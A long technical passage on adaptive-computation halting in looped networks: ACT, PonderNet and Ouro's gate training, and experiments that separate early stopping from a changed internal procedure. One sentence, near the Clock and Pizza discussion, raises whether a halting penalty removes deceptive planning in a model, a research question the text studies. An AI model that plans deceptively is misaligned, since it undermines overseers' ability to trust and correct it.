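ACT's loss allows both routes too, but they work differently because ACT takes a weighted average of the steps' answers before scoring it. Suppose the right answer is 10, and two steps with equal weights give 4 and 16. Their average is right, so ACT's loss on the answer is zero and neither step gets a correction. PonderNet scores the answers separately, and with squared error each has a loss of 36. Under ACT, these weights set how much each step contributes to a joint answer, and no single step has to produce a good answer by itself.

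Wu and colleagues trained models on a blend of the states from all eight loops, then had the output layer read only the state at which each token stopped. This made the models about 0.2 bits per byte worse, close to the 0.24 gap between their smallest and largest models.

The state that ACT carries over to the next item is also a blend, so changing the gate's outputs changes that item's starting state, even when the core is frozen. Freezing the core therefore guarantees truncation only within a single item.

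Graves approximates the penalty's gradient by treating $N$ as constant when differentiating the ponder cost $N + R$. The penalty therefore acts only through the remainder $R$, which shrinks as the gate outputs before the last one grow. It pushes each of those outputs upwards with the same force $\tau$ and does not push the last one.

Banino and colleagues call this gradient biased and say it can flow back only through the last computational step. In Graves's equations, the gradient does reach the earlier gate outputs, but only through the last step's remainder, and it leaves out the jumps in $N$. In the earlier example, raising the first gate output from 0.2 to 0.5 cut the ponder cost from 3.3 to 2.5. The gradient predicts a fall to only 3.0, because it doesn't account for the network taking one fewer step.

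Eyzaguirre and Soto, in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, attribute noisy gradients and unstable training to ACT's hard stop. Their version runs every step during training and keeps a running answer. Each step's gate output limits how much later steps can change that answer. The ponder cost is the sum of these limits, so it varies smoothly with every gate output. They also blend only the answers, which removes ACT's assumption that a weighted average of two internal states is itself a meaningful state. A smooth cost gives a more accurate gradient towards early stopping, but that gradient can still change the core.

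When Graves penalized the expected number of steps, the networks learned to lower the penalty by changing the core's states, without saving any computation. Their gate outputs were like 0.95, 0, 0, 0.95, whose running sum reaches the stopping threshold of 0.99 only at step 4. But if each output is a probability of stopping, the chance of stopping at step 4 is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 5%, and the expected number of steps is 1.14. The fourth step's state would then have only about 5% of the weight in the blend, so the networks made its values much larger, and it dominated the blend anyway.

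### Ouro's first stage and the collapse to late exits

Ouro's training separates the two effects more clearly than ACT does. In Stage I, Zhu and colleagues train the gate and the core together on

$$L_{\mathrm{I}} = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

which equals the loss at the start of this section with a uniform prior, apart from a constant. Both routes are open, so Stage I permits restructuring.

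Without the entropy term, exits build up on the last loop, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a feedback between the gate and the core. As the gate moves probability towards the later loops, those loops get more of the training signal and improve further, so the gate moves still more probability to them. Eventually every token exits at the fourth and last loop, and the network becomes a fixed-horizon procedure. The earlier answers then get no training signal of their own, and the first three loops train only as preparation for the fourth.

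The entropy term keeps some weight on the earlier answers, and a short calculation shows how much. For given losses, the exit distribution that minimises $L_{\mathrm{I}}$ is

$$p_t \propto e^{-\ell_t/\beta}$$

Suppose the four loops have losses of 2.20, 2.05, 2.01 and 2.00. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best exit distribution is 5%, 23%, 34% and 38%. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 changes it to 1%, 17%, 37% and 45%, which cuts the first answer's share of the training signal from about 5% to under 1%. Zhu and colleagues made this change after the first three trillion tokens of training, to reduce the conflict between the gradients of the task loss and the penalty and to let the model explore useful depths more freely.

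The feedback can also push the model towards early exits. Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same type of loss. When they skipped the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually, the gate soon sent nearly every token out after the first loop. The later loops stopped getting a training signal, and the model trained like an ordinary transformer with no loops. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it was still in that state when they ended the run after 2,267 steps. At 0.10 and 0.15 it recovered within about a thousand steps, and at 0.50 it never collapsed. The task loss did not reveal the collapse. At step 2,000, it was 2.38 in the collapsed run, and 2.36 and 2.39 in the two that had recovered.

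After training settled, the first loop's exit probability was 11% at $\beta = 0.10$, 14% at $\beta = 0.15$ and 20% at $\beta = 0.50$. The direction matches the formula, in which a larger $\beta$ spreads the exits, and hence the training signal, more evenly.

Marchenko and colleagues also tried a partial block on reweighting when they converted an ordinary language model into a three-loop one. In one run the gate had abandoned the middle loop, and that loop's loss rose to about 10. They then mixed a small fixed share into the loss weights:

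$$(1-\epsilon)\,p_t + \frac{\epsilon}{3}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, every answer keeps at least 1.7% of the loss weight, and the middle loop's loss stayed low. An exit distribution of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 changes only slightly, to 0.59, 0.30, 0.11. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 would fix the loss weights, so the penalty could no longer reach the computing weights this way.

Two runs used reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own answers. One let the gradient flow through the exit probabilities, and the other blocked it. The chance of exiting at the last loop fell from 29% to 3% with this gradient and stayed between 28% and 31% without it. Several other settings also differed between the runs, so blocking the gradient may not account for the whole difference.

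### Ouro's second stage

Stage II freezes the core and trains only the gate. For each token, Zhu and colleagues measure how much loop $t$ lowered the loss compared with the loop before:

$$I_t = \max(0,\ \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t)$$

They detach these losses and turn the improvement into a target probability of continuing,

$$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate then trains on the cross-entropy between this target and its own probability of continuing, $1-\lambda_t$, averaged over tokens and loops:

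$$L_{\mathrm{II}} = -\,\mathrm{mean}\big[w_t\log(1-\lambda_t) + (1-w_t)\log\lambda_t\big]$$

The threshold of 0.005 sets how much improvement justifies a loop. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, so the gate should almost certainly continue. An improvement of exactly 0.005 gives 0.5. Zhu and colleagues describe targets near 0 as the signal to exit, but with these constants the target never gets that low. A token that has stopped improving gets $\sigma(-0.25)$, or 0.44, which trains the gate to exit with a probability of only 0.56.

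Stage II therefore penalizes extra loops but can only cut the computation short. It can teach the gate to pick an earlier state, which the core still computes with the weights it had at the end of Stage I.

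## How can an experiment tell earlier stopping from a changed procedure?

Zhu and colleagues froze Ouro's core during the second stage of training, so that stage could change the stopping time but not the procedure. When the gate and the core train together, the step count can fall whether or not the procedure changes. To distinguish these cases, an experiment needs a second network trained without the penalty and a way to compare the two cores without their gates.

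### What the accuracy curves should look like

A forced exit takes the network's answer at a chosen step, regardless of the gate. A researcher can train two otherwise identical networks, one with the halting penalty and one without, force both to answer after every step up to the maximum $T$, and plot accuracy against steps. If the penalty only makes the network stop earlier, both cores perform the same computation, so the curves coincide at every step, even at $T$, which the penalised network seldom reaches when the gate controls stopping.

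If the penalty changes the core, the accuracy curves will usually differ. Because short and long plans conflict in gradient descent, one likely pattern is that the penalised core is more accurate at early steps and less accurate at late ones. A gap too large to be chance rules out the possibility that the penalty only makes the core stop earlier. Matching curves don't confirm that possibility, though, since two different procedures can be equally accurate at every step.

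The curves also show how much of a change in accuracy comes from stopping early. Let $A(U,d)$ and $A(P,d)$ be the accuracy of the unpenalised and the penalised core at step $d$. If the unpenalised network runs all $T$ steps and the penalised one stops at step $d$, then

$$\underbrace{A(P,d)-A(U,T)}_{\text{total change}} = \underbrace{A(U,d)-A(U,T)}_{\text{truncation effect}} + \underbrace{A(P,d)-A(U,d)}_{\text{restructuring effect}}$$

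Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the penalised network always stops at step 4 of a possible 8.

| Forced exit at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised core | 20% | 35% | 50% | 62% | 72% | 81% | 89% | 95% |
| Penalised core | 30% | 52% | 70% | 80% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The penalised network scores 80%, 15 points below the unpenalised network's 95%. Stopping the unpenalised core at step 4 would have lowered its score by 33 points, to 62%, and the changed core recovers 18 of those points.

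The restructuring effect depends on the step at which we measure it. It is +18 points at step 4, +2 at step 6 and −12 at step 8, so the penalised core is better than the unpenalised one at four steps and worse at eight. We can also split the 15-point drop in the other order, by first changing the core at full depth (83 − 95 = −12) and then stopping the new core early (80 − 83 = −3). Truncation then seems to lower the score by 3 points instead of 33. Both splits add up to the same total, but only the 33-point figure measures what earlier stopping would have done to the procedure that training finds without the penalty.

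Most halting networks stop at different steps on different inputs, so an experiment should score both cores at the step where the penalised network stops on each input, and then average the scores. Suppose the penalised network stops after step 2 on the easy half of the inputs and after step 6 on the hard half, and gets them all right. If the unpenalised core solves the easy inputs from step 2 onwards and the hard ones from step 6 onwards, it would also score 100% with these stopping times. At step 4, the average, it would score only 50%, and a comparison there would wrongly attribute the 50-point gap to a changed procedure.

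Psychologists face the same problem with people. They usually explain hurried decisions by saying that time pressure lowers only the threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before responding. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014), in *The Hare and the Tortoise*, tested this with judgements of brightness and found that stressing speed also lowered the quality of the evidence people gathered. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021), in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, had 20 people make 5,000 judgements each under five degrees of time pressure, and a model in which pressure moved only the threshold failed to fit. But a reply, *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects can be explained by a diffusion/fast-guess mixture model*, fitted the same data with evidence quality unaffected by time pressure, once it treated some of the very fast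 responses as guesses. The effect of time pressure may also depend on practice. In a 2014 study, *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, instructions changed the threshold throughout training but evidence quality only at the beginning. Psychologists also use a kind of forced exit, the response-signal method, which the 2014 review *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* describes. People answer when an unpredictable cue appears, so they can't adapt their approach to the time available. When the cue is late, however, some of them may have already decided and be waiting.

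### Testing the gate and the core separately

Popescu and colleagues used forced exits on a small looped transformer with four layers and up to six loops. Its task, MANO, is to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to 10 operations, modulo 23. They scored the answer after every loop and grouped the expressions by number of operations, which shows whether a core solves easy expressions early and hard ones late. The gate doesn't affect these scores, so a bad stopping rule can't explain a difference between two curves.

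The output layer can still produce a gap between the curves. If a network is trained mostly on its last answer, its output layer gets little training on early states, so its early accuracy may be low even if those states already contain the answer. To check this, a researcher can freeze both cores, train a new output layer for each step and compare the curves again. If the gap disappears, the penalty changed how well the output layer reads the early states, and there is no evidence yet of a different computation.

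Fitting a new gate to a frozen core tests the opposite possibility, that the states are good and the gate is poor. Popescu and colleagues froze the core and output layer of their trained networks and fitted simple and more flexible gates. They trained some gates on PonderNet's loss and others on a target like the one in Ouro's second stage, which depends on how much one more loop lowers the loss. If a new gate does much better than the original, the original gate was the problem. If it does no better, but the same kind of gate works well on a different core, the problem is in the states. Popescu and colleagues found this second pattern in cores that had been trained jointly with a gate.

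Another idea is to swap the gates of the penalised and the unpenalised network. Under pure truncation each gate would work equally well on either core, because the cores are identical. The trouble is that a gate reads a particular direction in the state, and a core that started from different random weights may use that direction for something else. The swapped gate would then fail even if both cores ran the same procedure. A safer swap exchanges the stopping steps instead of the gates. The researcher records where each network stops on each input, then reads the other core at those steps. In the invented example this gives four accuracies:

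| | Stopping at step 8 | Stopping at step 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpenalised core | 95% | 62% |
| Penalised core | 83% | 80% |

If the two rows were equal, the stopping step alone would explain the result.

### Finding the route

If the cores differ, the next question is whether reweighting or gate pressure changed them. Fixed-prior supervision rules out both, because the loss weights stay fixed and there is no gate. In the geometric settings of Popescu and colleagues, the first of six loops gets between 20% and 70% of the weight. If a core trained this way gives useful early answers, those answers don't require a learned gate.

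A closer comparison would set the fixed weights equal to the average exit distribution of a penalised network. If the resulting core matched the penalised one, shifting the training signal towards early answers would be enough to explain the change. If it didn't, the remaining difference would have to come from gate pressure or from the gate weighting each input differently.

Detaching the gate's input removes the gate pressure, which is the gradient that flows through the gate into the rest of the network, but still weights each answer's loss by its exit probability. At the start, joint and detached training therefore differ only in gate pressure. The gates may then learn different exit probabilities, which would make the loss weights differ too. A researcher can remove this side effect by recording the exit probabilities from the joint run and using them as the loss weights in the detached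 run.

### Running longer and removing the penalty

An experimenter can also run a core for more steps than it used in training. An anytime procedure should keep or improve its answer, while a fixed-horizon procedure's answer may get much worse soon after its horizon. The clerk who keeps running totals reaches 36 and stays there once there are no numbers left to add, but the clerk who ends by halving 72 would get 18 by repeating the last operation. Takabe and Wadayama's learned 15-step plan likewise fell behind when they repeated it.

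Both cores need this test, because a loop trained without a penalty can also break down past its trained depth, so only a difference between the cores is evidence about the penalty's effect. Popescu and colleagues ran a related test, keeping the six loops but giving their networks expressions with more than 10 operations. That shows whether the states still reflect the difficulty of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show how further loops would change them.

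Another check is to remove the penalty and continue training. If the penalty had changed only the gate, retraining the gate with the core frozen would restore the old step count and accuracy. In the invented example, the accuracy would not return, because the penalised core reaches only 83% at step 8 and recovering the other 12 points requires changing the core. The researcher can then unfreeze the core and see whether the 12 points return. If they don't, training has settled into a procedure that persists without the penalty that produced it. A control network should continue training with the penalty for just as long, since extra training might improve any network.

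### Packed steps or different operations

If the early states are better, the core may be performing the same operations as before in fewer steps, or it may be performing different ones. We can't tell which from accuracy curves. For the clerk's column of 1 through 8, a clerk who adds the numbers in groups of up to three writes 6, 21 and 36, while a clerk who uses the shortcut writes 9, 72 and 36. Both are wrong after the first two steps and right after the third.

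Testing more varied inputs can help. On the column 3, 1, 7, the shortcut gives (3 + 7) × 3 ÷ 2 = 15, while adding gives 11. But an ordinary test set may contain only columns on which the shortcut works, and someone has to suspect the shortcut before thinking of a column that exposes it.

Looking at the intermediate quantities is more direct. A *probe* is a small model trained to read a quantity from the network's internal state. If a probe can read 6 after the first step and 21 after the second, and can read the matching totals for other columns, that suggests packed addition. Finding 9 and then 72 suggests the shortcut. But a state that holds the whole column has enough information to compute any of these numbers, so a powerful probe might do the arithmetic itself.

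A causal intervention avoids this by changing the quantity and checking the effect on the answer.

| Procedure | Quantities after each step | Answer after adding 2 to the first quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One number at a time | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36 | 38 |
| Packed addition | 6, 21, 36 | 38 |
| Shortcut | 9, 72, 36 | 44 |

If the network is adding, the extra 2 carries through unchanged and the answer becomes 38. If it is using the shortcut, 9 becomes 11 and the answer becomes 11 × 8 ÷ 2 = 44. If the answer stays at 36, the network either wasn't using the quantity the probe found or was keeping a second copy of it. The intervention distinguishes the shortcut from addition, and the probe readings show how much addition the network does in each step.

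### Rival algorithms for one task

Researchers have to work out for themselves which procedures a real network might be running. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute, have done this for *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a dial with 59 positions. The networks reached perfect accuracy, and the researchers argue that they used two different algorithms to do it.

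Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The *Clock* adds the two numbers' angles. The *Pizza* takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out the answer from its direction from the centre. On a twelve-hour dial, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The method fails for opposite numbers because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint, although the sums are 8 and 10.

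This weakness makes the algorithms distinguishable. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the scores they give to a candidate answer $c$ are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. The Clock always gives the right answer a score of 1. The Pizza's score shrinks as the inputs get further apart, so on the twelve-hour dial it is 0.97 for 0 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. Both still rank the right answer first in these cases, which is why accuracy reveals nothing.

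Zhong and colleagues turned this into a measure called *distance irrelevance*, which is low when the right answer's score depends mainly on the distance between the inputs. It was 0.17 in a network they classified as a Pizza and 0.85 in one they classified as a Clock. They also measured how similarly the score responds to a small change in either input, since the Pizza requires the same response to both. The similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

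For a halting experiment, the most useful test in "The Clock and the Pizza" is removing all but one of a network's circles. A trained network usually keeps several circles with different spacings, which compensate for one another's errors. With only one circle left, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for inputs at certain distances, while the Clock network's accuracy did not vary with distance. A penalised core could have the same redundancy, so its characteristic errors may appear only after someone disables part of it.

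They also varied the architecture gradually between the two types of network. The trained networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a narrow range, with perfect accuracy on both sides. A researcher could similarly vary the penalty per step and check whether internal measures jump while accuracy changes smoothly. There is reason to expect a jump, because in the two-step gradient-descent example the best first step changes suddenly as early exits become more likely.

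In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each architecture and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each type. In both released networks, groups of neurons arranged the inputs in the same flat disc, which is the Pizza's geometry. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks. Neither of the earlier measures always separated the two architectures. The dispute is still about more than labels, because the newer paper's own statistical comparison found a very strong difference on the measure of response to small input changes, although the architectures were almost indistinguishable by the location of each neuron's strongest response.

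McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to describing the networks at different levels in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that all these networks apply several coarse constraints to the answer at once and choose the candidate that meets them all. (If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10.) At that level there is one algorithm, and the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to implement it, just as graph-search programs can store the list of places to visit in different ways.

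A halting penalty raises the same choice. Packed addition and one-at-a-time addition are the same algorithm if it only matters that the clerk sums the column, but different algorithms if the sequence of totals matters. Truncation is a claim about that sequence, so packing is already evidence against it. But if the question is whether a penalty removes deceptive planning, packing a plan into one step doesn't count as removing it. An experiment should therefore fix in advance which quantities it will compare. Otherwise, almost any result could count as a changed procedure, or as the same one.

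### Seeds, training signal and operating points

Two networks trained without a penalty will also differ if they start from different random seeds. In the uniformly weighted networks of Popescu and colleagues, a simple confidence rule needed an average of 2.19 loops to reach 95% accuracy, with a spread of 0.51 across three seeds. A difference of half a loop between two single runs could therefore be due to chance. Internal measurements can be even noisier. In these networks, the correlation between an expression's difficulty and how far the state moved at each loop was 0.35, with a spread of 0.48. A sensible baseline for the difference between penalised and unpenalised cores is the difference among unpenalised cores with different seeds. Comparing the states number by number would be misleading, because two cores can store the same information along different directions.

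Unequal training signal across steps is harder to remove because the penalty causes it. If a penalised network almost always stops by step 4, its answers at steps 5 to 8 get hardly any training. Low accuracy at those steps might mean that the core has a different procedure, or that it has had too little training to finish the old one. Briefly training the network further with equal weights on all steps would help to distinguish these explanations, because a core that was only undertrained should recover quickly.

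The unpenalised network is also not a neutral baseline, because its exits may collapse onto the last loop, as Ouro's do without the entropy term. Part of the gap between the two cores would then come from that collapse but look like a benefit of the penalty at early steps. A third network with fixed, equal weights would be a useful comparison.

The remaining confound is the choice of *operating point*, the threshold at which a halting method runs. A method can make more mistakes when it stops earlier, so most comparisons use a rule to pick one threshold for each method. Pagadala showed that the choice of rule can determine which method performs better. He kept a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro frozen and compared the model's own gate with a trained probe, a small model that estimates whether the current answer will still change. Both made one stopping decision per multiple-choice question.

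One rule picked the threshold that saved the most loops while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy on the development data. A stricter rule also required the upper end of a statistical estimate of that loss to stay within one point. Pagadala then applied the chosen thresholds to the same set of new questions, with these average savings over three benchmarks:

| Rule for choosing the threshold | Loops saved by the probe | Loops saved by Ouro's gate |
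| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of at most one point | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| Upper estimate of the loss also within one point | 23.9% | 18.6% |

The gate did better under the looser rule and the probe did better under the stricter one, and both differences were well outside sampling error. Under the looser rule, though, five of the six chosen thresholds lost more than one point on the new questions. Under the stricter rule, all six stayed within the limit, but the probe lost an average of 0.39 points and the gate only 0.08, so part of the probe's advantage came from using more of the permitted loss.

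Pagadala offers a partial explanation. The upper estimate grows with the number of answers that change between right and wrong, even if gains and losses cancel. In an exploratory analysis at equal savings of 20%, the probe changed the correctness of 1.3 answers per hundred and the gate changed 3.3. But an untrained stopping rule, which halts when successive loops give similar answers, changed more answers than the gate and still saved almost exactly as much as the probe under the stricter rule.

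The core was frozen throughout, so the reversal did not come from a changed procedure. Comparing a penalised and an unpenalised network at one threshold each could go wrong in the same way, and a difference in their savings would then be no evidence about their cores. Whole forced-exit curves avoid the problem because they use no threshold. Where a study needs one, Pagadala recommends reporting the results under several rules, along with the thresholds they select, and checking them on unfamiliar data. On Social IQa, a benchmark not used to choose the thresholds, the probe saved 48% of the loops by stopping most questions after the second loop, and lost 3.3 points of accuracy.

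## What have controlled experiments on small networks found?

In small networks, training that favours early answers can change the core, and the difference remains even when the network runs to its full depth. The best evidence comes from Popescu and colleagues' experiments on modular arithmetic. Earlier researchers varied the halting penalty itself, but they recorded only step counts and error rates, which are consistent with both truncation and restructuring.

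### The early sweeps

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and trained 20 networks at each value of $\tau$, the penalty for each step. On parity, where up to 64 bits arrive at once, networks without ACT were wrong almost 40% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. ACT networks averaged under 5% errors when $\tau$ was 0.03 or less, and did worse at higher penalties. On chains of up to ten logic gates, a high penalty reduced the networks to a single step, and they behaved like networks without ACT, which got at least 20% of sequences wrong. Networks with $\tau$ at 0.01 or less made almost no mistakes.

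Addition gave a more informative result, because the networks solved it perfectly at every value of the penalty $\tau$. In most of them, the number of steps grew roughly linearly with the number of digits, and the networks with the highest $\tau$ took about one step per extra digit. A higher penalty also generally meant fewer extra steps per extra bit on parity. Truncation alone could explain this only if the slower networks had idle steps, and more of them on longer inputs. Another possible explanation is that the networks with higher penalties did more work in each step, as Graves suspected. Reading out the intermediate answers would not have shown which explanation was right, because ACT doesn't train those answers to be useful on their own.

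Banino and colleagues repeated the parity task with ten values of $\lambda_p$, the prior's chance of stopping at each step. PonderNet failed only at 0.9, where the prior averages 1.1 steps. At 0.1, the prior averages ten steps, but the networks learned to use about three.

That is a strange result if the prior is simply a target. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, give a formula that may explain it. When each step is less likely under the prior than the one before by a constant factor, as in a geometric prior, the penalty splits into two parts:

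$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_G) = c\,\mathbb{E}[n] - H(p) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of steps, and for PonderNet's prior, ignoring the cap on steps, $c = -\ln(1-\lambda_p)$. The entropy term $H(p)$ favors spreading the halting probability over more steps. But a network that always stops at the same step has zero entropy whichever step that is, so its penalty depends only on $c$ and the number of steps. Stopping at step 3 is therefore penalized less than stopping at step 10, even under the ten-step prior ($\lambda_p = 0.1$). With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty per step, $\beta c$, is about 0.001 at $\lambda_p = 0.1$ and 0.023 at $\lambda_p = 0.9$.

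These networks take three steps for up to 64 bits, so they must process many bits at once. We can't tell whether the penalty made them do so, because they might have processed just as many at once without it and then kept running.

### Modular arithmetic with and without a gate

In MANO, Popescu and colleagues' six-loop networks evaluate expressions of up to ten operations modulo 23. For example, + × 3 9 20 means 3 × 9 + 20, which is 47, or 1 modulo 23. The input has no token for its length, which the network could use as a shortcut for deciding how long to run.

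Some networks trained without a gate, using fixed weights on the six answers. The weights were either equal or favoured early answers, at 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17% (the last answer gets the remainder from the geometric formula). In other networks, the gate and the core trained together on PonderNet's loss, with one of the same two sets of weights serving as the prior. The gate was either linear, meaning a weighted sum of the state, or a small two-layer network.

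Popescu and colleagues then measured how many loops each network needed, on average, to reach a given accuracy on new expressions. After training, they gave the gateless networks a confidence rule that stops the loops once the gap between the top two answers' scores is large enough. The other networks used their own gates, with the best value of $\beta$ for each kind of gate and prior. The table gives averages over three random seeds, with the spread for the 95% target. A dash means no network reached the target.

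| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | For 98% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, no gate | Same loop for every input | 4.50 ± 0.71 | 6.00 | – |
| Equal weights, no gate | Confidence | 2.19 ± 0.51 | 2.66 | – |
| Equal prior, linear gate | Its own gate | 4.49 ± 0.28 | 4.49 | – |
| Equal prior, two-layer gate | Its own gate | 4.30 ± 0.34 | – | – |
| Early weights, no gate | Same loop for every input | 2.50 ± 0.71 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
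| Early weights, no gate | Confidence | 1.38 ± 0.16 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Early prior, linear gate | Its own gate | 2.80 ± 0.30 | – | – |
| Early prior, two-layer gate | Its own gate | 3.58 ± 0.36 | – | – |

The gateless networks that stop at the same loop for every input allow the most direct comparison of cores. Moving the loss weights towards early answers cut the depth needed for 95% accuracy from 4.5 loops to 2.5. There was no gate in either case, so a different stopping time can't be the reason. (Three whole numbers can't average 4.5 or 2.5, so these averages probably cover only two of the three seeds, perhaps because the third missed the target.)

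Part of the difference could still come from how well the output layer decodes early states. But under equal weights, the first answer already gets a sixth of the training signal, so the output layer had plenty of training on them.

The early-weighted networks also did better late in the run, reaching 99% accuracy, which the equally weighted ones never did. In the gradient-descent example, a better first step meant a worse result later, but here moderate weighting toward early answers did not make later results worse. Stronger weighting, with 50% or 70% of the weight on the first answer, made the later states worse and lowered the highest accuracy the network could reach. At 70%, the last three answers share less than 3% of the weight.

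It is less clear what the early-weighted core does differently. If it completes ten operations in 2.5 loops, it handles about four per loop, compared with about two for the equally weighted core. If it carries out the same operations in bigger batches, that would be relocation. Popescu and colleagues did not look for the intermediate results in the network's states, so the core might instead be using another method.

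### The gap at full depth

Networks whose gate trained together with the core needed more loops to reach 95% accuracy than the gateless network, which stopped by a confidence rule. Under the early-weighted prior, they averaged 2.80 loops with a linear gate and 3.58 with a two-layer gate, compared with 1.38 for the gateless network. A bad stopping rule could cause this difference as easily as a bad core, so we need results that don't depend on stopping.

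Popescu and colleagues give such results for one representative network of each kind, both trained with the early-weighted prior.

| Network | After all six loops | When stopping early | Average loops when stopping early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed weights, no gate | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.26 |
| Learned gate, $\beta = 0.1$ | 76.1% | 75.4% | 1.59 |

The gap of 23.9 points after six loops comes from the core and the output layer, because neither network stops early in that comparison. Stopping early lowers the gated network's score by only another 0.7 points.

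New gates trained on the frozen gateless core came close to the accuracy of the last loop at a much lower average depth. But new gates on the gated network's core did no better than its original gate, even when they had two layers, so the weakness was in that network's states. The new gates worked better when trained with PonderNet's loss than with the target modelled on Ouro's second stage. The Ouro-based target made them stop later without improving accuracy.

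Forcing an exit at each loop showed that the gated networks were often less accurate at early loops, especially on expressions with many operations. Their gates had learned to give hard expressions more loops, but the later states weren't always accurate enough for the extra loops to help.

The way the gate distributes the training signal may explain the pattern. With fixed weights, the first answer gets 30% of the weight on every expression, however hard. A learned gate shifts the exits on hard expressions to later loops, so the early answers on those expressions get little training. Training then does less to make the core progress quickly on them. Popescu and colleagues attribute the damage to joint training in general and did not test this explanation separately.

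A gap of 24 points is also not typical. With the best $\beta$ for each kind of gate, at least some gated networks under the same prior reached 95%, though none reached 98%. Across the range of settings, a two-layer gate usually did better than a linear one but fell short of the gateless networks.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of a halting penalty. The gated network has a penalty, but it also has a gate that sets the loss weights, and the gateless network's fixed weights put it under time pressure too. A stronger penalty should make the two more alike, because as $\beta$ grows, the exit distribution moves towards the prior and the loss weights approach the fixed weights that produced the better core. The gate's freedom to depart from the prior, rather than the penalty's pull towards it, may have damaged the core.

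The sweeps over $\beta$ don't settle this. For the early-weighted prior, Popescu and colleagues tried values only up to 0.1. For the equal prior, they went up to 0.5 with a linear gate, and at high values the gate stopped at nearly the same depth for every input. At low values it exited at a wider range of depths but did not beat the simple confidence rule.

They also ran a smaller experiment on parity, with strings of 1 to 40 bits and three seeds per setting. All the networks got between 98.7% and 99.6% right. Those with fixed weights needed 1.30 loops on average under equal weights and 1.24 under early ones. Linear gates needed 1.77 and 1.42, and two-layer gates 2.37 and 2.28. The gateless networks were again quicker, although the difference between 1.24 and 1.42 is within the spread across seeds. But a learned gate did not lower accuracy here, and without refitted gates the extra loops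 could come from the stopping rule alone. The parity results therefore confirm that fixed weights work well without confirming that joint training damages the core. (The same researchers' tests on Ouro varied only the stopping rule, since its core was already trained.)

### Joint training that kept its accuracy

Moosa and colleagues trained gated looped transformers on the same type of arithmetic, with up to 14 loops and expressions of 3 to 16 operations. Their penalty amounts to about 0.022 per loop, minus a bonus for spreading out the exits. On expressions of these lengths, both the gated networks and a looped network that always ran to full depth were almost perfect.

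Training a gate together with the core therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Moosa and colleagues trained for 250,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for Popescu and colleagues, and put separate layers before and after the loop. They also scored each token at one randomly drawn exit instead of scoring the answers from all the loops. Any of these differences might have protected the core.

In these experiments, training went through two phases. While a network was learning the task, its number of loops rose, often almost to the maximum, and then fell while accuracy stayed high. In the second phase, the gate may have learned to skip loops that no longer changed the answer, or the core may have learned to do the same work in fewer loops.

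A researcher could take a copy of the network saved between the two phases, freeze its core, and train only the gate. If the number of loops fell as far as in the original run, with the same accuracy, the drop would not have required any change to the core.

Moosa and colleagues examined what the gates respond to, using a task in which the network lists everything that a given node in a graph depends on. They compared a gate that decides after every loop whether to continue with one that chooses the number of loops in advance. The first used more loops where the search went deeper into the graph and fewer where the latest output had made new nodes available. The second relied mainly on how many other nodes depended on the current one. The states inside the loop therefore seem to carry information about how far a graph search has got. But this is a correlation in networks trained with a penalty,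 so it doesn't show what the penalty changed.

The networks also did not learn a method that works at every size. Accuracy fell sharply on arithmetic expressions with more than 16 operations. On a set of standard algorithms such as sorting, it fell even at sizes between those in the training data. The penalty is unlikely to have caused the drop on the arithmetic task, because the ungated networks also failed on longer expressions, and networks with a gate that decided after every loop did somewhat better.

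### Adding long numbers

Some other networks trained with a halting penalty do handle inputs longer than those they trained on. In a parity task with training strings of 1 to 48 bits and test strings of 49 to 96, PonderNet got almost every test string right, while ACT's accuracy stayed at chance. PonderNet's average number of steps rose from about three to five on the longer strings.

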